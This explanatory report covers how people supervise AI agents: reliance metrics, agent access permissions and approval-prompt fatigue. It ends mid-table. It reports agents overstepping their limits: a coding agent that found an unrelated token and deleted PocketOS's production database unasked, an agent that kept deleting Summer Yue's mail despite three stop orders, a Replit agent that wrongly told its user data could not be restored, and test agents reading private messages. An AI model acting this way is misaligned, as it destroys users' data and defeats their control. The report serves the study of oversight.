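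Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with the AI does better than either would alone. To beat the AI here, the user would have to reject more wrong suggestions than correct ones. They rejected eight wrong suggestions and 11 correct ones, so the final score is 77, better than the user's 70 but worse than the AI's 80. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports a simpler measure, the "switch fraction", which is the share of disagreements in which the person ends up agreeing with the AI. Here it is 15/34, or 44%, but it doesn't measure whether the user was right to switch.

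In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time, or 39% if the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer about 70% of the time, with or without the highlighting. The researchers describe the low switching rate as under-reliance, but ignoring much of the AI's advice may have been sensible, because they had chosen the reviews so that the AI was right only half the time, while people working alone were right about 55% of the time.

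### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Scoring reliance by outcomes can penalize people for errors they could not have foreseen. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from their own.

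Suppose the 34 disagreements in the example consist of 20 bulk mailings, on which the AI is right 18 times, and 14 personal messages, on which it is right four times. The ideal user would follow the AI on all the bulk mailings and none of the personal messages, a reliance level of 20/34, or 59%. The real user's level is 44%, so they rely on the AI too little, even though they accepted 60% of its wrong suggestions. Even the ideal user would accept two wrong suggestions about bulk mailings, because nothing distinguished them from the 18 correct ones.

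Four scores show where the real user loses points:

| How the user decides | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the better adviser, in this case the AI (the baseline) | 80 |
| Follows the AI on the right 20 disagreements (the benchmark) | 86 |
| Follows the AI on 15 disagreements, chosen as well as possible | 82 |
| Follows the AI on the 15 disagreements that the real user chose | 77 |

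The four points between 86 and 82 are the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too rarely. The five points between 82 and 77 are the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong messages. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the six points between the baseline and the benchmark, which is the most that combining the two advisers could add, to get a reliance loss of 0.67 and a discrimination loss of 0.83.

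The two losses call for different remedies. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations made people over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this caused very little of the loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Telling people how accurate the AI was overall would have done little, because they needed help recognizing when it was likely to be wrong.

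Explanations don't necessarily help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But they increased how often people followed correct and incorrect advice by similar amounts. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. If most advice is correct, people can improve such a score by agreeing more often.

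### Why a whole task is harder to score

These measures require people to give their own answer before they see the advice, and that step changes their behavior. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to follow advice. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, and found that people who answered before seeing the advice had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

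With an agent, the user usually gives no first answer, because that would mean doing the task themselves. Someone who had already cleared their inbox by hand, for example, would have no reason to delegate the job. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* is deliberately limited to single choices between accepting an AI's answer and acting alone, which it contrasts with longer collaborations made up of many small decisions.

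Those small decisions rarely amount to accepting or rejecting the agent's work. A user might stop an agent after 200 deletions, restore three messages, tell it to keep receipts and let it continue. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the final answer matches neither the person's first answer nor the AI's advice, but when a person and an agent complete a task together, the result nearly always matches neither.

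Another problem is that researchers may score a task before a mistake becomes apparent. If the agent deletes a contract in October and the user first needs it in March, a researcher who scores the task in October will record a success. The user's goal can also change. Someone who sees a list of old newsletters may decide to keep the ones with recipes, and deletions that followed the original instruction will then look like mistakes.

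Finally, nobody knows how well the user would have done alone (the score of 70 in the example with 100 messages). Researchers can estimate this by randomly assigning some tasks to be done without AI, as METR did in its trial with software developers. The estimate is an average over many tasks, so it can't establish whether the user should have delegated a particular one.

### An experiment with plans and execution

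*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared people's trust with the quality of the agent's work, which avoided the need for a first answer. The 248 participants supervised a GPT-3.5 agent in a simulation. The six tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, changing an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. One group of participants could edit the plan, another could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent worked, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan that deserved the top rating or distrusted one that did not. They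 counted trust in the execution as calibrated if a participant trusted it when the result was correct or distrusted it when the result was wrong.

Participants' trust in the plans was calibrated 50% to 51% of the time in all four groups. Three of the agent's six original plans were flawed, so anyone who trusted every original plan would have scored 50%. Most people nearly did this. Depending on the group and task, trust was calibrated 75% to 97% of the time when the original plan was good and 3% to 27% of the time when it was flawed. "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)," one participant wrote. Supervising the execution didn't significantly improve calibration either.

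Involvement had mixed effects on results. The table shows how often the outcome was correct in three of the tasks and on average:

| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the agent put two transactions into one step of the plan and then carried out only one of them. People who could edit the plan could fix this, though few did. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and editing made it worse. The plan in the Japan task was also correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could correct that only during execution. Across all six tasks, neither involvement in planning nor involvement in execution reliably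 improved results. Each lowered people's confidence in that stage, and taking part in both was more mentally demanding.

The experiment therefore suggests that involving people helps when they can correct the particular mistake an agent makes, and can do harm when there is nothing to correct. It doesn't show how much people should be involved in general, because GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models and participants earned only five pence for each good plan or correct result. All three tasks with flawed plans were also the ones people had rated as riskier, so the design can't separate the effect of a bad plan from that of higher stakes.

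The score for trust in plans is also flawed because it depends on the plan's rating rather than the agent's results. Trusting the credit card plan counted as a mistake because the plan was imperfect, although the agent got the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. The agent failed 94% of the time when left alone with the Japan plan, but trusting that plan counted as correct because it had the top rating. Someone who predicted these outcomes well would have scored badly. The score also measures stated trust rather than reliance.

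### What other measures can show

Interruption rates, including those in the Claude Code records, are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 114 of the 124 people who could intervene during execution did so at least once, yet their trust was no better calibrated than other participants'. Interruptions are more informative when researchers know which actions were wrong, because they can then count how often users stop bad actions and how often they stop good ones.

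Researchers can seed defects, which means planting errors whose locations they know. Suppose a user catches 12 of 20 seeded errors and also finds six real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as seeded ones, there were probably about ten, so about four remain. This estimate is rough. With only 20 seeded errors, the user's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, which would leave between one and 11 real errors.

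Seeded errors can also mislead researchers because they may be easier to see than real ones, and because users who know about them may check more carefully than usual. Seeding many errors makes the agent less reliable than it normally is, so the experiment no longer shows how people behave with an agent that rarely fails. Researchers need to include sound work as well, because a user who rejects everything will catch every seeded error.

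Researchers can also compare perceived oversight with effective oversight by asking users how likely they are to notice an error and then measuring how many they notice. The gap can be large. In *Looks Fine to Me*, most people who missed a defect were confident in the result. Ma and colleagues found a similar gap in delegation, where professionals' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. But a small gap doesn't prove that someone supervises well. A user who is 60% confident of noticing an error in every job, and catches 60% of errors, has no gap on average but can't tell which jobs need attention.

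Regret can reveal outcomes that a user finds unacceptable even though the agent made no technical error, such as the email that Pochampally's participants wished they had confirmed before it was sent. But users can't regret an error they never notice, and they may regret a sensible decision that happened to turn out badly. Under-delegation causes little regret, because people seldom find out how much time an agent would have saved them. Decision theorists instead define regret as how much more the best available choice would have been worth than the one made. This definition includes missed opportunities, but calculating regret this way requires knowing what the alternatives were worth.

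Time spent checking measures part of the burden of supervision. It is a poor measure of how good the checking is, since a user can spend ten minutes rerunning an example that could never expose the problem. More time is also not always better, as Moray and Inagaki's objection implies.

### Putting a price on checking

Combining several of these measures would make up for some of their weaknesses. One workable protocol, a proposal rather than an established test, has four parts:

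1. Researchers measure the agent's reliability separately for each kind of task. This takes many runs: even 150 in a row without an error would only just rule out an error rate of 2%, at the usual 95% level of confidence.
2. They give users recorded agent work that contains known errors at those rates, along with plenty of sound work.
3. They let users decide which jobs to check, and charge them for each check and for each error they let through.
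4. They calculate which checks would have cost least on average, given what users could know at the time, and compare users with that benchmark.

Imagine a study in which each user supervises 350 office jobs over several weeks:

| Kind of job | Jobs | Error rate | Errors | Average saving from a check, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting newsletters | 250 | 2% | 5 | $0.64 |
| Filing receipts | 50 | 10% | 5 | $3.20 |
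| Answering clients | 50 | 20% | 10 | $6.40 |

A check costs $2 and, if done carefully, catches 80% of errors. An error costs $10 to repair if the user catches it and $50 if not, so each catch saves $40. The average saving from a check is therefore the error rate × 0.8 × $40, which exceeds the $2 cost for receipts and client replies but not for newsletters. A user who followed this benchmark would check 100 jobs and catch 12 of the 20 errors, at a total cost of $720, compared with $1,000 for checking nothing.

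Three users depart from the benchmark in different ways:

| User | Jobs checked | Errors caught | Total cost | Loss compared with benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | All receipts and client replies | 12 | $720 | – |
| Ana | All receipts | 4 | $940 | $220 |
| Ben | Everything | 16 | $1,060 | $340 |
| Carla | All receipts and client replies, carelessly | 6 | $960 | $240 |

Ben catches the most errors but has the worst result, because he spends $500 checking newsletters to save $160. A test based only on seeded defects would rank him first. He is under-delegating, and the remedy is to show him how reliably the agent sorts newsletters.

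Ana's loss has two parts, much like the two Guo and colleagues distinguish. If she had used all 50 of her checks on client replies, her cost would have been $780, so checking too little accounts for $60 of her loss. The other $160 comes from checking receipts when replies were more likely to be wrong. She might have skipped the replies because they were well written. Telling her where the agent tends to fail would help more than urging her to check more.

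Carla checks exactly the right jobs, so her choices and her spending on checks both match the benchmark and wouldn't reveal a problem. But she catches only 40% of the errors in the work she checks. She needs more skill, better tools or more time for each check. Until then, checking receipts isn't worthwhile for her, because at that detection rate it saves an average of $1.60 and costs $2.

The results depend on the prices. If an error that slipped through cost $500 instead of $50, checking a newsletter job would save an average of $7.84, and Ben would be right to check everything. Researchers therefore need to base the prices on the losses errors cause in users' real work, including losses to other people. They could also let users do a job by hand. At the original prices, an agent's client reply costs an average of $5.60, including the check and any errors. Someone who could write a flawless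 reply for $5 worth of time should write it by hand.

Researchers could tell half of the users the agent's error rates and let the others learn them from experience. If the informed users did much better, the main problem would be mistaken beliefs about the agent. If both groups did equally badly, the problem would more likely be how people choose or carry out their checks.

The protocol doesn't require a first answer from the user, and researchers don't have to wait for errors to surface because they already know where the errors are. They can extend it to longer tasks by offering a check for a fee at several points in each task and charging more for errors that users find later. They can then score partial interventions by how much they raise or lower the final cost. Scoring is harder when a user's correction changes what the agent does next, because researchers would have to rerun the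 agent many times from that point to estimate the effect.

Changing goals remain difficult to account for. Researchers can ask users to state what they want at the start and record any changes, then judge each of the agent's actions by the instructions that applied at the time. But many people find out what they want only by seeing what an agent has done, so researchers can't calculate a benchmark for them in advance.

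## Granting agents more account access than the task needs

The harm an agent's error can do depends on what the agent can change. Summer Yue's agent, for example, could delete her mail only because its login allowed deletion. Users usually set an agent's access when they connect it, before they have seen any of its work.

### How an agent gets access

An agent can reach an account or a computer in several ways:

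| Type of access | How it works | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The agent signs in as the user | Nearly everything the user can do, sometimes including changing the password |
| API key or token | The agent sends a long secret code with each command to a service's API, the interface that programs use | Whatever the key's scope allows, until it expires or someone cancels it |
| Delegated login | The user signs in to the service and approves a list of permissions, and the service gives the agent a token limited to that list | Only what the user approved |
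| Signed-in browser | The agent operates a browser in which the user is already logged in | Almost anything the user could do on those sites |
| The user's computer account | The agent runs as one of the user's own programs | Open, change or delete the user's files, including any that contain keys |

A credential's scope is the set of actions and data it permits, and it can be much wider than the user intends. Suppose a user wants an agent to suggest which emails to delete. The login the user provides also lets the agent delete and send mail. The agent runs on the user's laptop, where an old file holds the key to the user's website, so the website is also within the agent's reach, though the user never meant to grant access to it.

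The user's intention is stated only in the instruction, which an agent can misread or lose. A mail service checks only the agent's login credential, so it will carry out any deletion that credential allows.

### Why over-granting is easy

Some services offer only broad permissions. If a mail service has one permission for reading and another for everything else, a user who wants an agent to archive newsletters must also let it delete and send mail.

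Even where narrow scopes exist, choosing one takes effort. Railway, which hosts websites and databases, offers tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, according to Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers can limit a project token further to one environment, such as a test copy of a website. To use these levels well, a customer has to know what each one covers and make a new token for each job, whereas a single account-wide token works for every job. Users also find out immediately when a token is too narrow, because it causes an error, but one that is too broad causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

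Agents can also inherit access that the user built up for other reasons, for example by running under the user's own computer account. Sometimes the user cannot limit that access. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents and found no permission settings for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. Agent mode opened Gmail freely, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed permission to do so.

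Old access tends to persist because keys stay in files after a project ends, and some never expire. Access can also be hard to revoke. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner could not revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. A new session started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. As far as they could tell, the only ways to remove it were to use the operating system's own controls or uninstall the app.

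A user most needs to withdraw access when an agent has stopped following instructions. Screenshots on Willison's blog show that Summer Yue told her agent three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept deleting her mail. Canceling the agent's login to her mailbox would not have required it to obey, as her messages did.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers relied on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day on X. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, events unfolded as follows:

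1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
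4. It sent Railway's API a single command to delete the volume. The token was valid, so the deletion went ahead without any request for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping its customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

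When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation. The model wrote it after the event, and it may not describe what led to the command. The command is firmer evidence, and both Crane and Railway published it.

The agent also wrote that it had broken a rule against destructive "git commands". Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule's wording did not cover deleting a volume through Railway's API, though its purpose plainly did. Someone who relies on written rules has to anticipate each kind of mistake, whereas a token without permission to delete storage prevents the deletion whatever the agent's reasons for attempting it.

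### Where the accounts conflict

Crane and Railway disagree about the token and the backups:

| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have been narrower? | No, every token has full control | Yes, but the setup process did not make the right choice obvious |
| Did the deletion destroy the backups? | Yes, they were in the same volume | No, it made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept separate backups offsite |

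They agree that the token could do far more than manage domains, and that PocketOS did not get a clear warning of this when it created the token. Crane's complaint about scopes has some merit even if Railway is right that narrower tokens existed. The workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, and he mentions limits on kinds of action only for delegated logins. A token confined to staging could not have touched production. But PocketOS probably needed to manage the domains of its live service, and a token for production might still have been able to delete the production database. The safest credential for that job would have allowed only changes to domains.

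Railway did recover the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Before that, Crane was still waiting for an answer more than 30 hours after the deletion.

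Some press reports give a different ending. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, Chandler (2026) writes that PocketOS recovered from the three-month-old backup and still had significant gaps, but also quotes Railway saying it had restored the data. The timing of Crane's first post explains the discrepancy. He wrote it after restoring the old backup but before Railway recovered the rest.

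Reports also disagree on the date of the deletion. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* gives 24 April, while Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", although 25 April was a Saturday. Crane refers to 23 April as the day before the incident, so the 24th is almost certainly right. Leib also describes Cursor as Railway's product, but a different company makes it.

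### Similar deletions

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service for building software with AI, deleted data from a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin he could not restore the earlier version, but he recovered the data himself. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production ones, which protects live data even if an agent makes the same mistake again.

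Chandler describes another case from March 2026. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the education site DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to build a new website on the same infrastructure as his course platform. The agent created duplicates by mistake and deleted the platform's database while trying to remove them. Amazon's cloud service restored the database within 24 hours. Grigorev then added backups, tested them daily and turned on deletion protection, but did not change the agent.

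An agent can cause this kind of damage without a cloud account. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports a developer's September 2026 claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a Reddit post that has since been deleted, so it is much weaker evidence than the PocketOS case, where the provider confirmed the deletion.

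These cases show that one error can destroy data well outside the task. They can't be used to estimate how often agents delete things by mistake, because journalists favor dramatic failures.

### What a better model leaves unchanged

The expected loss from such errors depends on how often they happen, how much the agent can reach and how much of the damage is permanent. Let *N* be the number of tasks, *q* the probability of a destructive error in each one, *V* the value of everything the agent's access could destroy, and *u* the share of that value that nobody can recover. If each such error destroys everything within reach, the expected loss is

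*N* × *q* × *V* × *u*

Suppose a small company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year, and one task in 10,000 ends in a destructive error. The agent can reach all the company's data, worth $500,000, and there are no backups. The company could improve matters in three ways:

| Change | Error rate per task | Value within reach | Share lost for good | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | 100% | $50,000 |
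| Better model | 1 in 100,000 | $500,000 | 100% | $5,000 |
| Good backups | 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | 5% | $2,500 |
| Access to the test copy only | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | 100% | $200 |

The numbers are invented, and real errors often destroy only part of what an agent can reach. But a better model lowers only the error rate. In this example, it cuts the chance of losing everything in a given year from about 10% to 1%, but that loss would still be $500,000. If the company then trusts the better model with ten times as many tasks, the expected annual loss returns to about $50,000.

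A more capable agent might even gain access that its user didn't grant. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it, and a less capable one might not have found the token or worked out how to use it. Crane emphasized that his company was running the best model available. By Chandler's account, Opus 4.6 had been Anthropic's flagship until the middle of that month, so a cheap or outdated model probably doesn't explain the incident.

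Limiting what an agent can read and where it can send information is especially important for private data, because backups don't help if the agent emails that data to a stranger.

### Permission systems

Software can help users set such limits. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems for controlling what an agent may do for a particular user. They point out that a single policy for everyone doesn't work well. A rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines would frustrate a customer of a specialist travel service, and would be too loose for someone who never wants to share those details.

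They divide the work of a permission system into three stages. In the first, the user specifies a rule. Six systems accept ordinary language, and five offer a fixed choice, such as "always", "once" or "never". Three use labels that mark data as private or public, two have users write structured rules, and one accepts any program the user writes. Five others don't ask for rules. One system is counted twice because it offers two methods.

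Second, the system derives the rule it will apply. Nine systems can use exactly the rule the user specified. Seven use AI to predict a suitable rule from the user's request or other context, four use AI to translate the user's wording into a rule, and two do this translation with conventional software. For example, an AI system might turn "don't share my passport" into a ban on sending one particular file. If the ban doesn't cover a scanned copy stored elsewhere, the agent could still send that copy.

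Third, the system enforces the rule. Twelve systems do this with ordinary code, which always gives the same result for the same action. Several others have a second AI judge each action or write the code that does so. Those systems are more flexible, but their results can vary, and hostile text can mislead the second AI too.

Michael and Roesner conclude that no system combines low effort for the user, formally defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on AI. They think such a system is feasible, since many proposals achieve two of the three. One may already exist, because their own classification places a system called FORGE in all three groups. Its users write rules in ordinary language, AI translates them into formal rules, and ordinary code enforces those. The survey doesn't explain why FORGE falls short. The weak point may be the translation, because if the AI gets a rule wrong,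 the code will enforce the wrong rule every time.

None of the systems has a proof that its enforcement code is correct, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later. Commercial agents are better at letting users change permissions, but they mostly rely on asking the user about individual actions. Their settings can also be misleading. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though that action was set to "Needs approval", and the researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026. They could observe the products only from outside, and the companies may have changed them since.

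### Does narrow access make agents useless?

The principle of least privilege would have kept the PocketOS agent away from production. It means giving a person or program only the access a task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle for computer systems in 1975. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's general catalogue of security controls applies it to both users and programs acting for them. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists "excessive agency" among its ten main risks for applications built on language models, and advises developers to limit an application's functions and permissions.

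This guidance supports narrow access but doesn't specify which permissions a request such as "clear out the old mail" requires. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of Check Point goes further, arguing that each agent needs its own account, its own minimal permissions and a record of its actions. His company sells security products, but the advice addresses a real weakness, because users can't limit an agent that uses their account without also limiting themselves.

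One objection to narrow access is that the agent will keep getting stuck. People delegate partly because they don't know in advance what a task will involve, and an agent repairing a website may have good reason to open a file nobody thought of. Every missing permission interrupts the user or leaves the job unfinished. Michael and Roesner note that it is hard to keep designs that separate privileges between models flexible while an agent is working.

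Whether the interruptions are worthwhile depends on what the access puts at risk. Suppose narrow access blocks 5% of the company's 1,000 tasks, and sorting out each one costs $10. The company would spend $500 a year to cut its expected loss from $50,000 to $200. But if the agent could reach only a folder worth $500, the expected loss from full access would be $50 a year, so restricting it would waste money and be a form of under-delegation.

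Better tools can also reduce interruptions. One of the 21 systems, MiniScope, uses optimization to calculate the smallest set of permissions a task needs. Railway's newer connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens, doesn't store them on the user's disk, and lets the user choose which projects to include. A token that has expired or was never on the disk can't be found and reused. But an agent can still misuse any tool that can do damage, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" goes too far.

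Users can also give an agent broad permissions within a limited environment. PocketOS could have let its agent change or delete anything in staging, as long as it couldn't reach any production keys. If the agent had then tried its drastic repair, PocketOS would have lost only a test copy. This works less well for an inbox, where the user wants changes to the real mail. The user can still let the agent read everything and suggest deletions, then grant a separate permission to move the chosen messages to the trash.

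## Approval prompts and why users click through them

An agent can request a separate permission like this with an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse one action before it runs. An agent clearing an inbox might ask, "Run batchDelete on 212 messages?" and wait for an answer. The case for such prompts rests on four premises:

1. The user notices the request and reads it.
2. The user understands what the action would do, for example that this command erases messages permanently instead of moving them to the trash.
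3. The user can judge whether the action is right. Here, that means knowing whether the 212 messages include last year's tax receipts.
4. The user refuses if the action is wrong, and the refusal stops it.

A prompt protects the user only if all four conditions hold. If each condition holds 80% of the time when the earlier ones do, the prompt stops about 41% (0.8⁴) of harmful actions.

### Reading and understanding

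Phones provided an early test of the first two premises. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied Android when it listed an app's permissions on the last screen before installation and users had to accept them all or cancel. About 17% of the 308 people surveyed said they had looked at the permissions the last time they downloaded an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install an app, and four of them looked at the permissions. Of the other 20, ten knew about the list but ignored it, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who ignored it said they used to look.

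Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what app permissions meant. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones, and 53% of answers contained at least one right option. The wording probably caused some of the mistakes. Permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let the app charge their credit card. Still, a fifth of participants in the laboratory study could describe a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

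An agent's prompt has the advantage that it concerns a single action in a task the user has just assigned. But users see such prompts much more often, and people respond less to a warning the more they see it, which is called habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured habituation over three weeks in 102 students who downloaded and rated phone apps. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos. They also tested the students to make sure they knew the list, so ignorance can't explain any failure to reject a risky app.

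At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. Both groups had the same task, so the gap between them is good evidence of habituation, though some of the overall decline may have come from boredom or from learning that nothing bad happened. Students did somewhat better after a day or more without warnings. They saw fewer than five warnings per weekday, while a coding agent can show more than that in minutes.

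### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97%.

A high approval rate is appropriate if most requests are harmless, and Anthropic says they probably are. But an approval rate, like an interruption rate, doesn't show whether the user stopped the right actions. If three of 300 requests are dangerous, a user who refuses those three and six harmless ones approves 97%. A user who refuses nine at random also approves 97%, but lets through an average of 2.9 of the three dangerous ones.

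Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them for approval, so they are willing to disagree with it. But a plan is also more likely than a routine command to contain something a user wants to change, so the difference in approval rates doesn't show how much of the 97% approval rate for routine commands is due to inattention.

The same post describes a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

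About five in six testers missed the command even early on, so fatigue during the session can explain only part of the failure. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects. The stakes stayed equally low throughout the session, so the later decline is harder to attribute to them, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so a replication by someone without a product to defend would be valuable.

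### A few risky requests among hundreds

Suppose an agent makes 400 requests a week, four of them harmful. A user who takes 15 seconds to read each one carefully spends 100 minutes a week, or 25 minutes per harmful request. At $60 an hour, that time is worth $25. If careful reading catches 80% of harmful requests, each one caught costs about $31.

That is worthwhile if the harmful request would delete a production database, but not if it would cause a mistake that takes $10 to undo. Someone who clicks through requests of the second kind may be making the sort of sensible choice that Moray and Inagaki described. But the two kinds can look much alike, so the habit of clicking through minor requests can carry over to serious ones.

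The user gets little encouragement to keep reading approval prompts. If 1% of requests are harmful, there is a 37% chance that the next 100 will all be harmless.

The table shows how many of the four harmful requests would get through in a week, assuming that the user's chance of stopping each one is independent of the others:

| Chance of stopping each harmful request | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one gets through |
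|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 34% |
| 70% | 1.2 | 76% |
| 13.6% | 3.5 | Over 99.9% |

In the baggage-screening experiment, people found 70% of the tools when one image in 100 contained one. If four of an agent's 400 weekly requests were harmful, a user who caught harmful requests at the same rate would still let at least one through in about three weeks out of four. If software could safely remove 360 of the harmless requests, careful reading would take ten minutes a week instead of 100. One in ten of the remaining requests would be harmful, which should also make the harmful ones easier to spot.

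### How developers decide

Developers don't give every permission request the same attention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 software practitioners answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

Their decisions depended mainly on what the action was, how far it reached, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running:

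| Response | Kind of request or setting | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to approve | Read-only access | 98% |
| | Controlled or isolated environment | 82% |
| | Clearly limited scope | 81% |
| Less likely to approve | Deleting files | 69% |
| | Action that doesn't fit the task | 67% |
| Would never approve | Access to sensitive data | 62% |
| | Full administrator access | 56% |

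These rules of thumb are sensible because they direct attention to actions that could do serious or permanent damage. But they work only if the user can tell from the request what kind of action it is. One interviewee approved a request, and the agent did something other than what they expected.

A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading requests defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues therefore advise software makers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

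People who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its requests without much scrutiny. Wu and colleagues asked their 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Some developers may expect to catch problems when they review the code. They can catch a bad edit that way, but not a command that has already sent a password to a stranger.

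However, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without checking, including destructive commands and reading secrets.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard about and how many actions they approved. But giving agents more freedom may have led developers to run into more incidents, and a single survey can't establish which came first. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types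 of action without close review more often than others did.

The 61% figure may overstate the problem. It includes every developer who often approved at least one type of action without close review, and for any single type the share was between 21% and 36%. Quick approval can also be reasonable if the agent is confined to a test environment. But people who click without reading may not remember how often they do it, so the figures in both surveys could be too low.

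### Judging actions nobody asked for

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people refuse actions that go beyond a task. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

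One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, an AI model automatically allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including every one that overreached, for the participant to decide. The third group first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

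| How permission worked | People | Average requests per person | Overreach that went ahead |
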